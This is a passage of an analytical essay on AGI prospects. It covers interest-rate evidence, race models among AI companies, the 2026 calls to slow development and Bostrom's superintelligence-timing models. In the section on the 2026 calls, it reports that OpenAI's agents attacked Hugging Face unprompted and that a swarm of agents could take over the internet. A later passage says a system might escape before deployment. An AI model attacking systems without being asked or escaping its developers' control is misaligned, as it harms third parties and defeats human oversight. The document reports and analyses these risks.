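The risk of extinction has a similar effect through ρ, because people save less for years they may not live to see. If people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the interest rate with ordinary growth would be about 7%. The prediction holds even if investors don't know whether AI will turn out well or badly.

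When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper supports this reasoning with evidence from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

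Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they say much less about whether investors consider it possible. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 1% or jump to 30% after ten years. Using Chow and colleagues' values for ρ and γ, a 30-year bond would pay the following real rate:

| Chance investors give to explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
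|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| Certain | 21.3% |

The rate rises slowly because a safe bond is still valuable if explosive growth never comes. If it does come, an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the chance of an ordinary future. A 25% chance of explosive growth therefore cuts the price of a thirty-year bond by about 25%, which raises its annual rate by only about one percentage point.

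In May 2026, the 30-year inflation-linked US government bond yielded 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. That would fit a chance of about 20% that AGI will cause explosive growth if the normal rate is 2%, but no chance if the normal rate is 2.7%. Nobody knows the normal rate that precisely, and government borrowing affects it too. The bond market therefore can't show whether the chance is about 20% or zero.

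### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Uncertainty can push interest rates down. If AI might make some people rich and put others out of work, careful people will save more in case they lose out. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and add a term to the formula that lowers the rate as growth becomes less predictable. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth rises to about 7% a year on average, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because the future is uncertain.

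Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. One possible reason is that the gains go to shareholders, while people who rely on safe bonds expect to consume less and so want to save more.

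A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had used a different model and concluded that expecting such AI could raise interest rates considerably, because households would compete to build up wealth before it arrived. Since one economist can get opposite results from two reasonable models, the theory is a weak basis for inferring forecasts from bond prices.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If growth brings wonderful new products, such as drugs that slow ageing, extra money might stay as valuable to rich people as it is now. They would then still have a reason to save, and interest rates would not rise.

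The market may also be wrong, and investors who think so have little incentive to correct it. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction can bet on higher interest rates, but may die before they can spend the profit. Someone who expects AI to create enormous abundance could make the same bet, but would profit when money mattered much less. The bet pays well only if other investors change their minds before either outcome arrives, and that might take years.

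### Bond yields around model releases

Researchers can check whether interest rates move when investors learn something new about AI, instead of looking at the level of rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

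They compared yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. By Chow and colleagues' argument, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. The expected date of AGI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress.

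To test whether this was luck, they chose random dates within the same years and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the chance of so large a movement by luck around the good-news releases was about 4%. It was below 1% when they looked at only 15 trading days on each side of a release. A test that shifted the yield data in time, instead of choosing random dates, gave weaker results.

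People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answers "No", because in a simple economic model the falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi's revised paper concludes that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI. Both can be right, because a price can react to a possibility that investors consider real but unlikely.

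The effect implied by the simple model seems too large. In the model, an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by about 1.5 points, eliminating most normal growth per person. Investors seem unlikely to have become that pessimistic about the economy while paying record prices for shares in AI companies.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents another, from the economists Howard Kung and James Paron. If AI makes the economy grow, the government will collect more tax and repay its debts more easily. Its bonds become safer, so investors accept a lower yield. On this view, falling yields are a sign of optimism about AI.

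*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Dan Björkegren, reports that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. AI progress alone would not explain this difference. Investors may care about who will receive the profits.

The releases may also not have moved the bond market at all. Thirty events is a small sample, and leaving out two or three of them can make the result statistically insignificant. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when bond investors had much bigger news to react to. Shares in NVIDIA, which sells chips to most AI developers, showed no clear pattern around the releases. If investors had learned something important about the future of AI from a new model, NVIDIA's share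 price should have been one of the first to move.

### What lenders charged in late 2026

By November 2026, investors were charging AI's biggest spenders more to borrow. *KI-Anleihen* (2026) reports that a Meta bond due in 2056 yielded 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, a premium about 0.9 points higher than on a similar Meta bond from April. Over the year, the premium on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds rose by about half a percentage point, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies outside AI. A bond from CoreWeave, which has much less cash, was trading at about 75% of its face value.

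Shareholders were nervous too. The hyperscalers lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results, according to Finance.ua. Moody's did not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027, but it did not expect AI to raise productivity much across the economy that year.

These prices are better evidence about whether companies will repay their debts than about whether AGI is coming. A bondholder receives the same interest whether Meta builds a superintelligence or only improves its advertising, so lenders mostly care about the chance that the company runs out of money. A company could run out of money even if AGI arrives on schedule, because a rival might build it first or competition might drive its price down to the cost of electricity.

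## The race between AI companies and whether anyone will stop

A company that runs out of money has to stop building AI, but a company could also decide to stop, which would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. Many people believe that competition rules this out:

1. Whoever builds AGI first will gain so much wealth and power that latecomers may never catch up.
2. A company or country that stops alone gives up the prize without removing the danger, because its rivals will carry on.

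Therefore firms and states will keep trying to build AGI, however dangerous they think it is.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about the United States and China in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as saying that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind for good, so any agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable.

Premise 1 may be false. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself because better AI brings in money that pays for still better AI. It distinguishes this from a temporary head start, which rivals can overcome. But companies' belief in premise 1 is enough to predict what they will do, even if the premise is false.

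### Why firms might race at a loss

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the race in 2016, in which each team chooses how careful to be and more care slows it down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises their conclusion as a "race to the precipice", in which competition makes teams give up safety for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about one another's progress.

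Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a similar choice, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm. They find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

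A simplified race with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

- Several identical firms each divide a budget between speed and safety.
- A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed.
- The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its own budget that the winner spent on speed.
- Winning safely is worth 100 points. A catastrophe costs every firm 100 points, and losing a race that ends safely costs nothing.

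Suppose three firms each spend 10% of their budgets on speed. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 100 × 0.9/3 − 100 × 0.1, or 20 points. If one firm doubles its spending on speed to 20%, its chance of winning rises to a half and the overall risk of catastrophe rises to 15%. This raises its expected payoff to 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.15, or 25 points. The other two have the same reason to speed up. With *n* firms, this continues until each spends (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its budget on speed, at which point no firm can gain by changing its spending alone.

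| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that quits if the others don't slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −29 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With four or more, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each still does better by racing than by quitting. A firm that quits is still exposed to the catastrophe but loses its chance at the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

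This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI while spending billions to develop it. It also means a company can want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because the rules would restrain its rivals too.

### Which policies would change the race

The race is safer with fewer firms in both versions. A firm can also make it safer by committing to go slower, if its rivals believe the commitment. In the simplified race with three firms, if one commits to spending only 20% on speed, the other two do best by cutting their own share from 25% to 24%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 25% to about 23%. All three firms benefit, though the one that made the commitment gains less than a point. If it commits to 10% instead, the risk falls to about 20%, but the firm loses 3 points, so self-interest supports only a small commitment.

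Limiting firms' resources is less reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could then raise the risk. The researchers also see some promise in a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

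*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns dates to a similar race, in a scenario that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Scenario | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies follow a common rule on research | 69 | 6% |

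The common rule is the one that would be best for the companies themselves, ignoring everyone else. Even so, it slows them enormously.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would put half their compute into research. The model therefore can't show that companies will race this hard. It is more useful for comparing policies. For example, making every company spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, would reduce the risk only to 54%, because the companies would respond by putting 75% of their compute into research.

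Gan is also less optimistic about one company setting an example. When one company holds back, its rivals slow down a little if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, but they speed up if the prize is smaller. In either case, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

### Whether enough danger would stop the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Every player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so its size cancels out when a player compares acting now with waiting.

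*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this kind of reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose two sides can build superintelligence or refrain, and that nothing happens if both refrain. If *W* is the value of winning, *D* the cost of a catastrophe and *q* its probability, then building alone is better than refraining together only if:

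*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold probability of catastrophe is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game becomes a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to refrain if it is sure the other will too. Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more.

This is a good reply to the claim that no agreement could be stable. But mutual racing is stable too, since a side that expects its rival to build AGI still wants to build it first. The argument also assumes the danger is fixed, but in the simplified race above, a firm whose rivals had all stopped could build AGI slowly and almost safely, so it would be tempted to start again. An agreement to stop is therefore most stable if AGI is dangerous even for a careful developer with no competition.

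Some people accept the danger but want a responsible country or company to race so that it can solve the safety problems first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that much safety research consists of detecting when a system is becoming too dangerous. A developer gets little benefit from that warning if the race keeps it from holding back.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, much as the incentive argument would predict. But in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project also published a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor compared parts of the plan to a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to set politics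 and self-interest aside.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democracies and eventually with authoritarian governments.

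Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Dario Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They committed to little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to let in independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

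Governments were less receptive. President Trump dismissed the call and described the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they control its pace. He suspected they really wanted regulation to protect them from competitors.

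Sacks is right that either company could slow down on its own. But in the race models, a company has a reason to want a common rule even if its fears are sincere, so asking for one isn't good evidence of bad faith. It isn't good evidence of public spirit either, since a rule could be profitable.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

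On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

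Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is the incentive argument applied to countries.

Much of the criticism came from people who wanted stricter limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them, because the only federal bill it had supported was much weaker.

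### Whether any company has slowed down

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

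The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

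OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a finished model protects its potential users but doesn't necessarily slow work on the next one.

These delays are small compared with the recent acceleration. At the roughly doubled pace that METR found, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks and still achieve in a year what used to take about 21 months.

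So companies have made some sacrifices for safety despite competition, but no leading company has left the race. The simplified model also predicts small voluntary sacrifices. Anthropic's sacrifice may not have hurt it much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have been responsible. January will be a harder test, because Amodei has said the delay will continue if safety hasn't improved enough.

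### Technologies that people held back

People have sometimes turned down technologies they had strong reasons to use. AI Impacts calls these cases "resisted technological temptations" and has studied nuclear power as one of them.

Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then voted narrowly in 1978 not to switch it on. Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and Germany shut down its last three in 2023. All three countries gave up working technology they had spent heavily on. Public fear can therefore outweigh a strong economic incentive, even when experts consider the fear exaggerated.

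Human cloning is a more complete example. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries have banned cloning to produce a baby, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. But the incentive was never very strong, because few people want a clone and a country with clones would have no military or economic advantage over its neighbours. The procedure was also unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

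Like nuclear power, AI needs large, expensive sites that a government can find and inspect and that only a few companies can build. It also makes many people uneasy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

The rewards of AGI are very different from those of nuclear power. Germany could close its reactors and still buy electricity from France, which kept its reactors running. A French reactor doesn't threaten to make the German economy obsolete, but many people think a rival's AGI would. Germany's decision reduced the number of reactors in the world but did not end nuclear power. To prevent AGI, everyone able to build it would have to refrain.

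Even a nearly universal taboo can fail in this way. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite a broad scientific consensus against this, and later went to prison. A single researcher with modest equipment can edit embryos, but building AGI by today's methods takes huge data centres, so a ban on AGI would be easier to enforce at first. Enforcement would become harder as computation got cheaper and algorithms improved.

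The precedents show that governments can restrict a valuable technology, especially after a frightening accident. They are weaker evidence that every capable country would give up AGI, because none of these technologies offered such a large reward for being first.

### Effort without success

Strong incentives make it likely that people will keep trying to build AGI, but they don't show that anyone will succeed. European rulers paid alchemists for centuries to turn cheap metals into gold. The potential reward was enormous and nobody managed to stop the attempts, but they failed because chemistry can't turn one element into another.

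The race models can't establish that AGI can be built, because they assume it and address only how fast and how safely it would happen. Companies also have an incentive to build whatever customers will buy, so competition could draw money away from AGI if specialised programs turned out to be more profitable than general ones.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that companies keep trying to build AGI until 2040, and a 50% chance that they succeed by then if they do. The chance that they build AGI by 2040 is then 45%. If they were certain to keep trying, it would rise only to 50%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether their methods will work, which doesn't depend on how valuable AGI would be.

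## Nick Bostrom's case that not building superintelligence is also dangerous

The claim that humanity needs AGI can be used in three ways. It can be a reason to build AGI, because AGI would prevent harm that nothing else could. It can be a prediction that people will try to build it, because they have so much to gain. Some people also treat it as evidence that AGI is feasible, but wanting something badly doesn't make it possible, as rulers' failed hopes of getting gold from alchemy show.

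It is more reasonable to predict that people will try to build AGI, but that doesn't mean they will succeed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposes that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the "technological completion conjecture." Even if it is true, it applies only to possible technologies, so it can't show that AGI is possible. Humanity's need for AGI also gives companies only a weak motive to build it. Protection from nuclear war, for example, would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing for it, so it is hard to sell.

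Bostrom has looked closely at whether humanity's need for AGI is a good reason to build it. He writes mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person in almost every field, which many people expect soon after AGI.

### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger. A state risk adds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. The longer a soldier keeps looking over a parapet, the more likely he is to be shot, and the longer the world has rival nuclear powers, the more likely it is to have a nuclear war. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from passing from one condition to another and ends once the change is complete. Running across a minefield twice as fast, for example, doesn't halve the danger.

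Building superintelligence is a transition risk, but a superintelligence that did what people wanted could reduce many state risks. It could deflect asteroids, for instance, or help governments avoid wars. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, writing that AI differs from other global dangers because it could also help against them.

Bostrom says there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all. Suppose that superintelligence would protect people from another dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not protect them from superintelligence. Humanity would then face both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but only the danger of superintelligence if superintelligence came first.

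However, that reasoning assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. Bostrom thought in 2014 that the danger would probably fall over several decades, as researchers learned to control such systems. He judged that a ten-year delay would add very little state risk and might make the transition much safer.

### When a delay is worth it

Bostrom's comparison can be written as a rule using three probabilities. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Let *p* be the chance that AGI causes such a catastrophe if people build it now, and *p*′ the chance if they build it after a delay. Let *s* be the chance that another existential catastrophe, which AGI would have prevented, happens during the delay.

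- If people build AGI now, humanity's chance of coming through is 1 − *p*.
- If they wait, it is (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*′).

Waiting is better if the second number is larger, which means:

*p* − *p*′ > *s* × (1 − *p*′)

The last factor is close to 1 when AI risk is small, so a delay is worth it, roughly, if it removes more AI risk than the other risk that accumulates in the meantime.

Using the rule requires estimates of the risks. The best-known ones come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists his chances of existential catastrophe over a century:

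| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

The figures for nuclear war and climate change are low because these catastrophes could kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord explains that he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with existing arsenals to cause human extinction.

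The next table covers a ten-year delay. It spreads each risk evenly over the century and uses Ord's 10% as the risk of building AGI today. It also assumes that AGI would immediately and completely remove the other dangers, which favors the case for building it sooner.

| Other dangers counted | Risk per century | Risk in ten years | The delay is worth it if AI risk falls from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|---|
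| Nuclear war and climate change | 0.2% | 0.02% | 9.98% |
| The same two, if each is ten times as likely | 2% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Everything except AI | 6.7% | 0.67% | 9.4% |

Nuclear war and climate change therefore provide almost no reason to hurry if the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe. Ten years of safety research would offset the risk from both if it reduced AI risk by just one five-hundredth. The case for hurrying is stronger if all the other dangers count, and engineered pandemics make up half of that total. But researchers would still need to reduce AI risk by only about 0.6% of its current level each year to offset them.

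Ord's 10% also covers the whole century, including the possibility that nobody builds such AI. The risk if somebody does build it must be higher, so a delay could remove more risk than the 10% suggests.

These numbers are one person's judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, relied largely on predictions from Metaculus. His estimate for AI was similar to Ord's, but those for climate change and engineered pathogens were about a third as large. By 2024, Ord thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The second row of the table shows that even a tenfold increase in both would make little difference.

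Assuming that the risks are spread evenly over time may be a bigger mistake. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that natural dangers tend to be state risks, while the much larger dangers that people create often come from transitions. Engineered pandemics become more likely as biotechnology improves, so a decade's delay might be much more dangerous in the 2040s than it is now. Delay would also be more dangerous if AI short of AGI made biological weapons easier to produce before anyone had built the defences.

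### Could the other dangers be much larger?

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes Kenzi Amodei's argument that Bostrom underestimates state risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilisation spreading through space. Some step between star formation and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to get past. People call this step the "Great Filter".

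If the filter lies ahead of us, something destroys nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage. Superintelligence that turned on its makers is unlikely to be the cause, because it would probably spread through space, where astronomers might see it. The filter would then have to be some other danger. If that danger usually strikes before a civilisation builds superintelligence, we would have a strong reason to build it quickly.

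The argument depends on where the Great Filter is. If the hard step was the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, and the absence of visible alien civilisations is no cause for alarm. An AI could also destroy its makers without colonising space, so AI itself could be the filter. The Great Filter is a reason to be less sure that the other risks are small, but it doesn't show that they are large.

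The argument also depends on how much of the protection requires AGI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* describes more limited applications, such as assistants that help leaders understand a fast-moving crisis and systems that help countries negotiate agreements they will keep. If people can use these tools during the delay, the dangers they prevent don't belong in *s*, and waiting is less dangerous.

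### Counting everyone who will die anyway

Twelve years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) made a much stronger case for speed. It depends on ordinary deaths, mostly from disease and ageing, rather than nuclear war or climate change. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to find treatments that would keep people young and healthy.

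Bostrom was partly answering Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. He replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is just as true. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during an operation but is also in danger without it.

The simplest version of his argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it:

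1. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
2. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If people kept that death rate for ever, they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
3. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
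4. This is more than 40 years if *x* is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

By this rule, people should accept a 97% risk of extinction if they want only to maximise their own expected years of life. The acceptable risk is lower if superintelligence would add fewer years. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

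Bostrom's 2026 conclusion differs so much from his 2014 judgement in favour of delay because he now takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only people who already exist. In 2014 he also gave weight to everyone who might live in the future, though he noted even then that people who cared only about those now alive would have more reason to hurry.

With this change, waiting carries a far higher risk. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about 37 times Ord's estimate of the yearly risk from everything except AI. Over a ten-year delay, the average person would have a 22% chance of dying. By this standard, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated a 10% risk from AI.

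### How long to wait

Choosing between now and never leaves out the most realistic option, which is to wait until AI is safer. Bostrom therefore also works out the best time to launch superintelligence. In his basic model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

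*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is immediately. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
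| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting longest before launching superintelligence makes sense when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting achieves so little. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, since the safety work is soon done.

The risk is still enormous at the recommended launch time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to 32%.

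To make the model more realistic, Bostrom then discounts future years of life by 3% a year, since many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. In the example with a 50% starting risk, this extends the wait from about 9 years to 15. If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the 33rd century is worth as much as next year.

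Other changes have opposing effects. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should accept more risk. But few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die today or live twice as long, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already expect many. Accounting for this favors caution and lengthens most of the waits.

People would also disagree about the best launch date, because someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay that a healthy 20-year-old probably would. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

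### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The most useful of these models distinguishes between being able to build AGI and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI-ready system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, followed by diminishing returns.

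If that is right, a month of delay is more useful after developers have the system than before. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", like a ship that crosses the open sea quickly but approaches the dock with care.

Developers could also base the length of the pause on test results. They would keep testing the system as they make it safer, launch it early if it does well and hold it back if it keeps failing. This works better than choosing a date in advance, provided the developers are willing to act on bad results.

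That condition may be hard to meet. Unless its rivals agree to stop too, a company can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and leads are short. Racing to build the system could also use up the lead or goodwill that would make a pause possible. The plan also assumes that a powerful system is fairly safe until its owners deploy it, but it might escape or be stolen before then.

Bostrom is also wary of official pauses. A badly designed one might drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. If chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. He lists many such problems but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than evidence that pausing would make things worse.

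### Consent and people's actual preferences

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live, but not what they want. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

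Some of them might change their minds if they thought it through, since people accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits. But many people also want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they recognise. A calculation of life expectancy leaves out these wishes, which don't come from getting the arithmetic wrong.

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a surgeon operates on one patient who can refuse, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom nobody had asked.

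Bostrom partly protects himself against these criticisms by saying that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and by leaving the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström doesn't think this is enough. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the problem to publish first, and fears that AI executives will use the paper to justify going faster.

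### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom himself did much to make philosophers take that loss seriously. In a 2003 paper he argued that even a very long delay in technological progress could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In 2013 he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

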